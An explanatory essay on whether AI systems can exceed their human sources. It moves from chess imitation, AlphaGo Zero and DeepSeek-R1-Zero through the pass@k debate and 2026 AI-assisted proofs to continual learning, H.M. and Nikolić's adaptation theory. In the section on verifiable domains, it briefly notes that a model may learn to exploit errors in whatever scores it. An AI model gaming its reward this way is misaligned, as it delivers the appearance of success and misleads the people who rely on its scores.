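The chess models surpassed the players whose games they learned from only at low settings of temperature, which controls how a program chooses from a model's predictions. At a temperature of 1, the program plays each move, including blunders, as often as the model estimates that people would. A lower temperature favours the likelier moves. The usual method is to raise each probability to the power of 1/temperature and rescale the results to total 100%. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%. Near zero, the program almost always plays the likeliest move.

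Zhang and colleagues explain this as a majority vote, since the likeliest move is the one that most of the players would choose. Voting can make a group better than any of its members. Suppose three judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent:

- All three are right: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6%
- Exactly two are right: 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 43.2%
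- The majority is right: 21.6% + 43.2% = 64.8%

With 101 such judges, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. But if the judges always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time, however many there are. And if three independent judges are each right only 40% of the time, voting lowers the accuracy to 35.2%. Voting on chess moves is a bit more forgiving because there are many possible moves, and the best one only needs more votes than any other move, not more than half.

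Zhang and colleagues also prove that temperature matters in an idealized version of the problem, in which every teacher contributes equally in every situation. At a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator performs exactly as well as its teachers do on average, so it can't outperform the best one. A low temperature can help if a teacher knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random, or if each teacher is an expert in different situations and guesses in the rest. In both cases the correct answers fall on one option, while the random errors are spread over many.

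In the chess games, most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than five points in some positions. This fits how weak players lose. They often play reasonably until they make one blunder, and different players blunder in different positions.

The 1,500 model's failure also fits the explanation. In positions that came up often enough to compare, the players in its training data chose more similar moves than those in the other two sets, so a vote had less to correct. The researchers suggest that a 1,000-rated player is like a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same relationship doesn't hold between 1,500-rated and 2,000-rated players. If stronger players mostly share the same blind spots, voting will help least when a system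 has to outperform the best humans, though one failed model is weak evidence for this.

The experiment refutes the claim that an imitator cannot surpass the people it imitates. It is much weaker evidence that an imitator can surpass the best humans, because 1,500 is an ordinary amateur rating. Zhang and colleagues state that they have shown the removal of errors, not an ability to find solutions that no human expert could devise.

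A model trained by imitation may also exceed its sources in ways other than removing their errors. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call error removal "skill denoising" and distinguish it from skill selection and skill generalization. In skill selection, a model relies on whichever expert is good at the question. In skill generalization, it goes beyond what any one expert could do, for example by combining facts that different experts know, as Swanson did in his suggestion about fish oil. Abreu and colleagues study these effects with simulated experts who each know part of a network of facts, and find that the diversity of the training data matters for these effects too.

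### Go without human games

To build the AlphaGo program that beat Lee Sedol, DeepMind trained a network to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it through games against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues left out the human games. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, had only the rules and began by playing random moves.

Its network looks at a position and outputs a probability for each move, as well as a prediction of who will win. Training repeats the following cycle:

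1. Before each move in a game against itself, the program simulates 1,600 continuations. It concentrates on moves that the network rates highly, that have worked well in earlier simulations or that it has hardly tried.
2. It chooses a move according to how often the search visited each one. These choices are usually much better than the network's own first guesses.
3. The training procedure adjusts the network so that its guesses move closer to the results of the search, and its predictions closer to who actually won.
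4. The improved network guides the search in the next games, which makes the search stronger as well.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0. A larger AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and then beat AlphaGo Master, a program that had won 60 online games in a row against the strongest professionals. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, then used nearly the same method for AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with a separate network for each.

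| Program | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days of training | AlphaGo Lee | 100 | – | 0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days of training | AlphaGo Master | 89 | – | 11 |
| AlphaZero at chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| AlphaZero at shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| AlphaZero at Go | AlphaGo Zero, 3 days of training | 60 | – | 40 |

Stockfish, a champion chess program, and Elmo, a champion shogi program, relied on hand-written knowledge of their games. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, although it used 5,000 specialized chips to generate its training games. When playing, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

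Silver and Schrittwieser's team trained a second Go network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, but on expert human games. This network is the most useful comparison for the experience condition. It was better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting professionals' moves and which professionals would win, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within a day of starting to train.

A good predictor of human moves has to predict human mistakes, and it is not trained to favour strong moves that professionals would never consider. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later chose previously unknown variations over them.

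These results show that a machine can surpass people at Go without human games, but not that learning from human games would have prevented it from doing so. AlphaGo Master used human data and still beat every professional it played. Its heavy loss to AlphaGo Zero suggests that the human data may have weakened it somewhat, though it still played far above the level of the best people.

AlphaGo Zero also relied on the perfect simulation that Go allows, during play as well as training. It had a rating of 5,185 with search, but without search its network was rated 3,055, slightly below the first published version of AlphaGo. On this scale, a player rated 200 points higher wins about three games out of four.

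### What DeepSeek-R1-Zero gained from experience

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed unusually clearly what reinforcement learning can add to pretraining. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains, DeepSeek skipped the usual training on examples of good answers when it made R1-Zero. The company rewarded its pretrained model, V3, according to fixed rules that checked, for example, whether the final answer matched the known one or a program ran correctly.

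*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, from 15.6% to 71.0%. Majority voting over several answers raised it to 86.7%, so the mechanism that helped the chess models helped here too. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages, which DeepSeek fixed in R1, the finished model, by alternating reinforcement learning with training on selected examples. R1 scored 79.8%, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares with the average human competitor. The average competitor is far below the best mathematicians, so R1-Zero is better evidence of how much experience can add to imitation than of superhuman ability.

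R1-Zero learned through a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts each problem several times, and the method compares each attempt with the others. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, give the formula for how strongly an attempt counts:

(reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

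Suppose a model tries a problem 16 times and gets it right four times. Each correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong answer earns 0, so the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct attempt a value of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely and the steps in the wrong ones less likely. But if all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

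Some researchers therefore doubt that reinforcement learning gives language models any new abilities. If a model must succeed occasionally before it can improve, training might only make it succeed more often.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

The dispute turns on a measure called pass@k. A model gets k attempts at each problem, and the problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, then

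pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The model's score is the average over all the problems in a test. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, while pass@k for a large k measures how many problems it can solve at all.

Pass@1 and pass@100 can move in opposite directions. For example, on a test with two problems, a model might solve the first in 10% of its attempts and the second in 5% before training. After training, it might solve the first in 90% of its attempts but never solve the second. Its pass@1 would rise from 7.5% to 45%, a huge improvement for its users. But its pass@100 would fall from 99.7% to 50%, because it could no longer solve the second problem.

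Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, an original 32-billion-weight model solved about nine percentage points more problems with 128 attempts than its trained version did. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered pass@256.

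A model with hundreds of attempts can hit the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes. The original model had solved 25 of the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions, 24 of them with at least one sound argument. On two problems, they also checked whether the original model was already likely to give the trained model's answers, and it appeared to be. They concluded that current reinforcement learning only makes better use of what the original model can do.

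Other results point the other way:

- *ProRL*, a 2025 study of much longer training on a wide range of tasks, found gains on puzzles that the original model did badly on.
- *KARL* (2026), a study of agents that search for information, found that a trained model did better with two attempts than the original did with 16.
- *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features associated with reasoning that were inactive early in reinforcement learning and active by the end.
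- *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports improvements in both pass@1 and pass@256 for three families of models.

Not all of this is strong evidence against Yue and colleagues. Sixteen attempts are too few to test their claim, since their original models often overtook the trained ones only with more attempts. The curriculum method adds a teacher's guidance on problems at the edge of what the model can solve, so some of the new ability may come from the teacher. Yue and colleagues had already found that a model can gain new abilities through distillation, which is training on a stronger model's written reasoning.

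Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, provide a better test. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. They created a new programming language and new puzzles for it, so the model could not have seen solutions during pretraining. On one family of puzzles, a model with four billion weights failed every problem in the test set, even with 128 attempts at each.

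Ordinary reinforcement learning failed, as the GRPO formula predicts. So Sun and colleagues first gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. Partial credit alone soon stopped helping, with fewer than 1% of the programs fully correct. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The model showed little visible improvement for about 450 training steps, but then its success rate rose suddenly, and it eventually solved the whole family of problems.

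This shows that reinforcement learning can give the model an ability it lacked in practice. It also explains why a proof described in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) is less restrictive than it sounds. The proof shows that a family of methods cannot make progress if the original model never produces a correct answer. Partial credit avoids this problem by rewarding partly correct attempts.

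In other tests with simulations of bouncing balls, trained models could handle harder versions of familiar problems and combine skills they had learned separately, but they did much worse when a problem called for a different kind of idea.

The distinction between a new ability and a more reliable one also becomes less important in long tasks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on small steps can produce chains of reasoning that the original model lacked. If a model gets each step of a 20-step proof right half the time, it will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it will complete the proof in more than a third of its attempts. The original model could already do each step, but it was so unlikely to finish the proof on an ordinary computing budget that the ability to finish it is new in practice.

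Yue and colleagues accept that pass@k loses its meaning for astronomically large k, because random typing would eventually produce every correct answer. Their results also cover only particular methods, and they suggested that longer training or richer interaction with an environment might do better. The pattern they found appeared again in *What Broke & Why* (2026), where a model given 64 attempts per problem solved 20 of 30 problems before reinforcement learning and 19 afterwards. The developers cancelled a longer training run as a result, though they had not tried the ProRL method. The most plausible reading is that simple right-or-wrong rewards mainly improve reliability, while partial credit and carefully chosen tasks can extend what a model can do.

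### AlphaProof and the theorems of 2026

Mathematics suits this kind of training unusually well because a proof checker can verify an attempt without being given the answer. DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five human contestants solved. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and AlphaProof took up to three days, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. DeepMind reported that the program had trained on variations of the contest problems until it could solve the originals. AlphaProof combined human data with a great deal of experience, but it had not yet outperformed the best young mathematicians.

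By autumn 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that no one had managed to prove. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on November 20. Three days later, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which means that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent of a matrix grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix.

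Alpöge also announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he worked on it with an internal version of Claude for about six weeks. He chose which approaches to pursue, and Claude proposed and developed the arguments. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Claude made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Two groups that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics confirmed the proof on November 21, although no human yet fully understands it.

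It is too early to know how much of this mathematics is new. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026), the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says that an October result from OpenAI, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, used many things "that people had toyed with" but had never managed to put together. A system could in principle do this by combining what it had read. Keating's first impression of the full Riemann proof was that it was completely different.

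Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a rival proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI, a 900-page draft that mathematicians are still checking. If it is correct, a single person was able to prove the theorem, and the AI result is better evidence of speed than of exceeding human ability.

The public accounts of these results describe how people used the models but contain little about how the companies trained them. The models very likely went through both pretraining and reinforcement learning, as current language models generally do. They could also learn from Lean's error messages as they worked, which counts as experience in Silver and Sutton's broad sense.

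So the theorems can't show whether experience was necessary. Nobody has tested this against an equally large model that learned only from human text. Even that model could solve new problems if it made enough attempts and a proof checker picked out the correct ones. In mathematics, a high pass@k is therefore useful even if the model doesn't learn from its failures.

The giant lookup table, which needs no experience of its own, already cast doubt on the impossibility claim. Distillation is a more practical problem, and it threatens the feasibility claim as well. Suppose a company uses reinforcement learning to make a model that surpasses people at mathematics, then trains a second model only to imitate it. If the imitation is good enough, the second model also surpasses people, although it has learned nothing from its own actions. A defender of the experience condition can reply that some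 machine along the way had to learn from experience. That may be true, but it is a weaker claim than that every superhuman machine must do so.

The claim about efficiency is the best supported. Self-play was the quickest known route to the highest level at Go, and reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's score more than fourfold without any worked examples. But imitation can work better once a more experienced teacher exists. DeepSeek found that its small models did better when they imitated R1 than when they went through the same reinforcement learning themselves.

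All this evidence comes from games, programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the results. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof does not extend much beyond such areas, and that the same models could struggle to plan a wedding. Yang and colleagues point out that feedback becomes less reliable when a task has no exact answer, because a model may learn to exploit errors in whatever scores it. So even if experience is the best way to achieve superhuman mathematics, it may be harder to use elsewhere.

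### A model that knows only what was known in 1911

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, has proposed a more direct test of whether a machine can go beyond its data. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as suggesting training an AI system only on what was known up to 1911, then seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would regard success as a sign of artificial general intelligence.

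The test is appealing because we already know the answer and can be sure the system did not read it. If a model succeeded after learning only from old texts, that would refute the view that imitation can't lead to major discoveries. If it succeeded after reinforcement learning, that would show that human data and experience together are enough, but not that either is necessary.

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, expects such a discovery to be especially hard for language models. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, divides discovery into finding patterns in data, deducing consequences and inventing new explanations. He thinks language models are good at finding patterns and rapidly getting better at deduction, but lack a mechanism for inventing explanations. His main example is general relativity, because Einstein had very little data showing that it was needed, so looking for a shorter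 description of the observations would not have led to the theory.

If Zahavy is right about general relativity, the case counts against the view that discovery requires one's own experiments. Einstein did not need new measurements of his own to find the theory, although he did have the experience of living in a physical world and seeing his earlier attempts fail. He worked largely from established physics and thought experiments, and astronomers tested his prediction about the bending of starlight only in 1919, after he had published the theory.

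Researchers have started to build models that could take a test like this, though none is close to passing it. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a 13-billion-weight model trained on 260 billion word fragments of English published before 1931. They gave versions of it a few example programs in Python, a language invented decades later, and asked for new ones. With 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved only a few simple ones, using one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the most interesting case, talkie was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the function to decode the message by changing a plus sign to a minus.

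That is a small step beyond the training data, and far short of general relativity. A modern model of the same design did better on standard tests, but about half the gap disappeared when Levine and colleagues removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

Other models have earlier cutoffs. Michael Hla trained a 3.3-billion-weight model on about 22 billion word fragments from before 1900 to see whether it could work out ideas from modern physics, according to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* This is less than a tenth of talkie's training text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes the model whose cutoff is closest to Hassabis's date and focuses on checking whether it lacks later knowledge.

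That is hard to guarantee because old books can have modern introductions and archives can misdate documents. Despite the filtering, talkie still contains information about the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. The simplest alternative is to tell a modern model to pretend that it is 1911, but this is also unreliable. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that later knowledge still affects the answers, especially when it is indirectly related to the question.

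One way to check whether text from after the cutoff leaked into the training data is to ask the model about later events, as the 1913 project did with a set of 2,344 historical events. A correct answer suggests a leak. Another way is to measure the probability the model assigns to a description of each event, which should fall for events after the cutoff. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a project on classical Chinese texts, found a gradual fall that started before its 1840 cutoff, partly because the court chronicles that made up much of its later material ended in 1820. Models without that cutoff showed a fall too. A fall in probability is therefore weak evidence that no later text leaked in.

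Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, because the rewards can carry modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues used a current Claude model to judge talkie's answers, and an earlier version of talkie wrote in the style of internet lists after this training. The danger is more serious for a physics test, because a judge who rewarded every step towards general relativity would give the model the answer a little at a time. A fair test would have to reward only what a physicist of 1911 could check, such as mathematical consistency and agreement with known observations.

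The shortage of old text is another obstacle. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion word fragments from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. The models that proved theorems in 2026 are far more capable. A model limited to text up to 1911 would have even less to learn from, so if it failed to find general relativity, that might only be because it had too little text to learn physics well.

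## Whether learning must continue while the system acts

AlphaGo learned nothing during its match against Lee Sedol, because DeepMind had stopped training it beforehand and its weights stayed fixed. Almost every language model now in use also has fixed weights, whereas a person's brain keeps changing while the person works. Some researchers think machines need the same ability. Under this stricter version of the experience condition, a machine can exceed human intelligence only through continual learning, which means lasting change in what it knows while it is in use, without a separate training run.

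AlphaGo is a counterexample to the stricter version in a single domain. It is harder to say whether a machine with fixed weights could outperform people at whole jobs, or at research that takes years.

### Four ways to adapt after release

A model with fixed weights can still use new information. The quickest way is in-context learning, where the model picks up a task from its current input, or context. If you give a language model five invented words with their meanings, it can use them correctly in its next sentence. OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated this ability in 2020, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, and some models can now take in up to two million word fragments at once, or about 25 novels. But the model keeps nothing it learned this way after the session ends.

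The program around the model can save notes in a file or database and put the relevant parts into the context of a later session. Developers can also change the weights while a model is in use, or train a new version to replace it.

| Way of adapting | What changes | How long the change lasts | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current context | The text the model reads before each output | Until the session ends or the program shortens the text | A maximum length |
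| Notes and memory files | Text stored outside the model | Until someone deletes it | Hard to use for anything words can't express |
| Weight updates during use | The weights, or a small set added to them | Until later updates overwrite it | Possible damage to older knowledge |
| Retraining between versions | The weights of the next model | As long as that model is in use | Slow and expensive |

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of AI agents, puts these into one formula. At step n, a system has weights θₙ and stored state sₙ, such as notes, and it gains experience eₙ. A learning procedure U produces the next weights and state:

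(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

When an agent's model is frozen, θ stays the same and only s changes, so whether the agent learns continually depends on whether its notes count as part of what it knows.

Deployed systems mostly rely on context and notes. When Claude seems to remember a user, it is reading from a separate database, as Transformer explained in January 2026. Agents such as Claude Cowork and Codex now save memories and reusable procedures. Their developers set the rules for this, but the agents have some choice about what to keep.

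### The dispute over on-the-job learning

Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Sutton, popularized the lack of continual learning as an explanation for why language models had not replaced more office workers. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) described spending over a hundred hours building language model tools for his podcast. He found their work mediocre, but complained mainly that it never improved. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions were bad for the first few paragraphs and improved after he rewrote one and explained why, but the next session began without that improvement.

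Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake. The next student reads notes on what went wrong, tries to play and is also sent away. Patel thinks no set of notes would let a beginner play well at the first attempt. The comparison is persuasive for skills that a model lacks entirely, but less so for the work he describes, which is editing transcripts. There, a language model is more like an experienced saxophonist, who can do a lot with a page of written comments.

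He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any office job as easily and quickly as a person. In December 2025 he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, published there in August 2026, he still held that notes passed from session to session cannot make an AI as competent as a person at a whole job.

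In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton and Javed give a more general reason for continual learning. They argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's picture of it can only be approximate, so the agent has to keep updating that picture. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the updates have to change the model's weights, since a model with fixed weights can get today's news from a search engine.

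Other researchers expect existing methods to be enough. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI argues in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that the problem doesn't matter for the current course of AI progress, and he expects larger systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks models could transform the world without ever learning continually. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that researchers would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

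Andrew Lampinen, who led the work on learning to experiment from records, takes a position between the two. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, he agrees that people are still much better than models at building on what they have learned. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, while models trained on a huge number of tasks can still be slow to learn a new field. But he doesn't think continual learning is obviously necessary for any particular goal, since a model that learns a field less efficiently than a mathematician may still find something new in it.

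Patel's own argument also gives little support to the claim that continual learning is necessary. He expects that if AIs could learn on the job, their copies would pool what they learned, so that one AI would in effect learn every job in the world and might soon become superintelligent. That would make continual learning a quick route from current models to superintelligence, but it wouldn't rule out other routes.

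### What agents gain from remembering

Several tests from 2026 measure how much agents with fixed weights learn from earlier tasks. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gives agents series of related problems in six areas, including software, disease forecasting and poker. In one series, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing names and inconsistent formats. An agent that remembers the earlier questions should need fewer searches for the later ones. Halfway through, the names and formats change, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

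The researchers ran each agent with and without memory of earlier problems and compared its average scores:

gain = (score with memory − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

For example, an agent that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. The best result was 25.4%, from the simplest method, leaving the whole history in the context. The same model gained 18.2% when it had to keep its own notes. One dedicated memory system gained only 8.6%, although it was the most expensive method tested. Agents often formed a wrong belief early on and kept it even when the feedback contradicted it.

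*Continual Learning Exam* is closer to office work. Its 120 tasks come from 89 professional roles, and each task is a series of five assignments, with later ones building on earlier ones. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all assignments and completed 23.3% of the series. But a pass rate doesn't distinguish a failure to learn from the difficulty of the work. An agent also has to pass each assignment to reach the next, so one early failure can make it miss several later ones.

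Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant test for research in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*. They had five agents work through series of machine-learning problems, with about 30 minutes for each. The agents kept their files, results and conversation from problem to problem in one set of runs, and started afresh each time in the other. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the agents with memory led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the end, the average lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents still scored higher with memory than without it.

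So memory made these agents faster but hardly better. That is weak evidence about how much memory would help over a research career, because an agent can rediscover a useful trick within half an hour but can't repeat ten years of work. The tests also provide little evidence about learning in the weights, since, as Asawa and colleagues point out, they included no method that does this.

### Changing the weights during use

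The traditional obstacle to updating weights is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material destroys a network's older abilities. Researchers disagree about how serious it still is. Sutton considers it "totally curable", while Transformer calls it as inevitable in modern language models as in the tiny networks where researchers discovered it. Transformer also mentions evidence that larger models may forget more, but Lampinen cites studies that found the opposite. He also argues that developers routinely train a model in several very different stages, which they could not do if forgetting were severe. This is a good argument, although developers plan those stages carefully and can mix old material with new.

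A model that seems to have forgotten a fact has sometimes only failed to retrieve it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes writing facts into a model one after another. Even when later updates stopped the model from answering correctly, the probabilities it gave to possible answers sometimes still showed a trace of the earlier fact.

Engineers can limit the damage by leaving most of the network unchanged. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones that take up about as much memory as a short phone video. LoRA works for modest changes but not for large new skills. Google's Titans design adds a small memory network that updates its own weights when it receives surprising input. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes a later Google method, Nested Learning, in which some parts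 of the network change quickly and others hardly at all. It outperformed several standard designs in Google's tests, but an IBM engineer says it does not solve forgetting.

A model can edit its own weights. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), researchers at the University of Illinois and elsewhere gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its weights and some graded mathematics problems, with the usual training tools switched off. Its best edit raised its score on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves. Continual learning requires gains to build on one another, but these did not because every session started from the original weights.

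Companies have practical reasons to keep weights fixed even if they can prevent forgetting. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) considers losing certification a bigger drawback than the computing time, because every safety review and test applies to one set of weights. Notes are also easier to undo than changes to weights. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for running language models safely, points out that an operator can correct or delete a stored memory without retraining. Separate weights for each user would also be expensive. Patel estimates that a large model runs efficiently only when it handles thousands of requests at once, so a private copy might need over a hundred times as much computing power per request.

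The fact that few products use continual learning is therefore poor evidence that it can't work. It is also poor evidence that machines don't need it, since the companies may be accepting a weaker product for now.

### The patient H.M.

Henry Molaison, known to researchers as H.M., lost the ability to form new long-term memories after epilepsy surgery in 1953, when he was 27. The surgeon had removed parts of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, which the brain needs to store new experiences. As Nikolić describes, Molaison could still hold a conversation, read a text or watch a film. Two years after the operation, he scored 112 on an intelligence test on which the average is 100.

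H.M. is good evidence that being intelligent at a given moment doesn't require lasting learning at the same time. It does require earlier learning, which he had from his first 27 years. He could also keep a thought in mind as long as nothing distracted him, so he still had something like a language model's context. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares language models to people with this kind of amnesia, because what a model learns in a session is lost when the session ends.

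The comparison with a system whose weights are frozen isn't exact, because H.M. did not stop learning altogether. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, though he did not remember having done the task before.

A career of discovery would have been much harder for H.M. A mathematician with his condition who was working on a year-long problem would have to relearn her own new ideas from her notes every morning. At 250 words a minute, she could read about 120,000 words in an eight-hour day, the length of one long novel, but that would leave her no time for mathematics.

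At the start of a session, a language model can read many times as much text as H.M. could have, and far faster. Notes can therefore help it much more than they could have helped him, as long as they can express what it has learned.

The theorems of 2026 are consistent with this. The public accounts of the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs do not mention any changes to the models' weights during the work, which took days for Navier–Stokes and weeks for Riemann. However, Alpöge guided Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis, and he could remember what had happened the day before. Nobody has yet shown that frozen models can carry on a research programme for years without a person who remembers the earlier work.

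### Nikolić's levels of adaptation

Nikolić instead uses H.M. to argue that a brain must adapt at more levels than ordinary AI does, even when it is not forming new long-term memories.

In *Practopoiesis*, Nikolić (2014) proposes that living things adapt through a hierarchy of mechanisms. Lower levels hold general knowledge and use it to build and adjust the more specific levels above them. For example, genes provide rules for changing the connections between neurons, those connections form a network, and the network produces behaviour. He calls each step from general to specific knowledge a traverse. To count as a separate level, a mechanism must receive its own feedback from the environment.

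A thermostat has one traverse, because it acts on the room but never changes its own rule. An ordinary neural network has two, because a learning rule changes the network and the network then acts. Nikolić proposes that people have a third, anapoiesis, which quickly reconstructs knowledge for the present situation, for instance by bringing it from long-term memory into working memory. A species has a fourth, because evolution changes its genes.

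Nikolić's "variety" argument (2015) is meant to prove that people need the third level. H.M. could understand unfamiliar five-word sentences without new learning, and Nikolić thinks a brain with a single level of stored knowledge has too few states to tell most of them apart. His count of states is far too low because it adds up the settings of the synapses instead of multiplying them. On his own figures, the synapses store 4.6 × 10^14 bits, which allow 2^(4.6 × 10^14) joint states. Giving each of the 2 × 10^18 sentences its own label takes only log2(2 × 10^18), or about 61 bits. Nikolić also claims that doubling the brain's variety would require doubling its size, but one extra bit would be enough.

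### Templates or a grammar

On a more charitable reading, the argument is about how much a brain can store at once. H.M.'s synapses could have been in any of 2^(4.6 × 10^14) states, but they were in only one at a time, and all his knowledge had to fit into that one. Nikolić describes memory as a set of stored templates that the brain compares with what it sees or hears. If every sentence needs its own template of at least 61 bits, the brain has room for about 7.5 trillion templates. Storing all the five-word sentences would take roughly 250,000 brains.

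On that reading his conclusion follows, but only because he treats the brain as a lookup table. A grammar needs far less space. His 14,250 words (8,250 nouns, 3,000 verbs and 3,000 adjectives) take about 140 kilobytes to store, at ten letters per word and eight bits per letter. With the added rule "adjective, noun, verb, adjective, noun", the system can recognize all 2 × 10^18 sentences. Understanding them takes more than recognizing their form, but it doesn't require a separate entry for each one.

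His argument from vision has the same problem. He assumes that people can tell apart 10,000 kinds of object and hold four objects in mind at once, which gives (10^4)^4 = 10^16 possible scenes. He then lets each object appear in 10,000 forms and gets 10^64 scenes. The correct total on his assumptions is (10^8)^4 = 10^32, because each of the four objects has 10^4 × 10^4 = 10^8 possibilities.

Either total far exceeds the 10^22 states he gives a brain with the third level, so his own solution would also fail if a brain needed a separate state for every scene. If it can recognize the objects one by one, two levels may be enough.

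### Whether in-context learning is the missing level

A fast middle level could still be useful, though this argument does not show that it is necessary. In Nikolić's account, slow learning during development teaches the brain how to make quick adjustments. Stored concepts then take less than a second to adjust the network to the current situation. He suggests that switching individual neurons on or off would be enough for these adjustments.

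He later turned this idea into a proposal for AI. In *On AI, Brain, and Mind Research. Q&A with Danko Nikolić*, he describes "stateful gates", which would sit between a neural network and its learning algorithm and rewire the network for a second or so. He believes certain proteins in the membranes of neurons do this in the brain. He expects the gates to make continual learning possible and remove the need for huge amounts of data and computing power, but he gives no test results in the Q&A.

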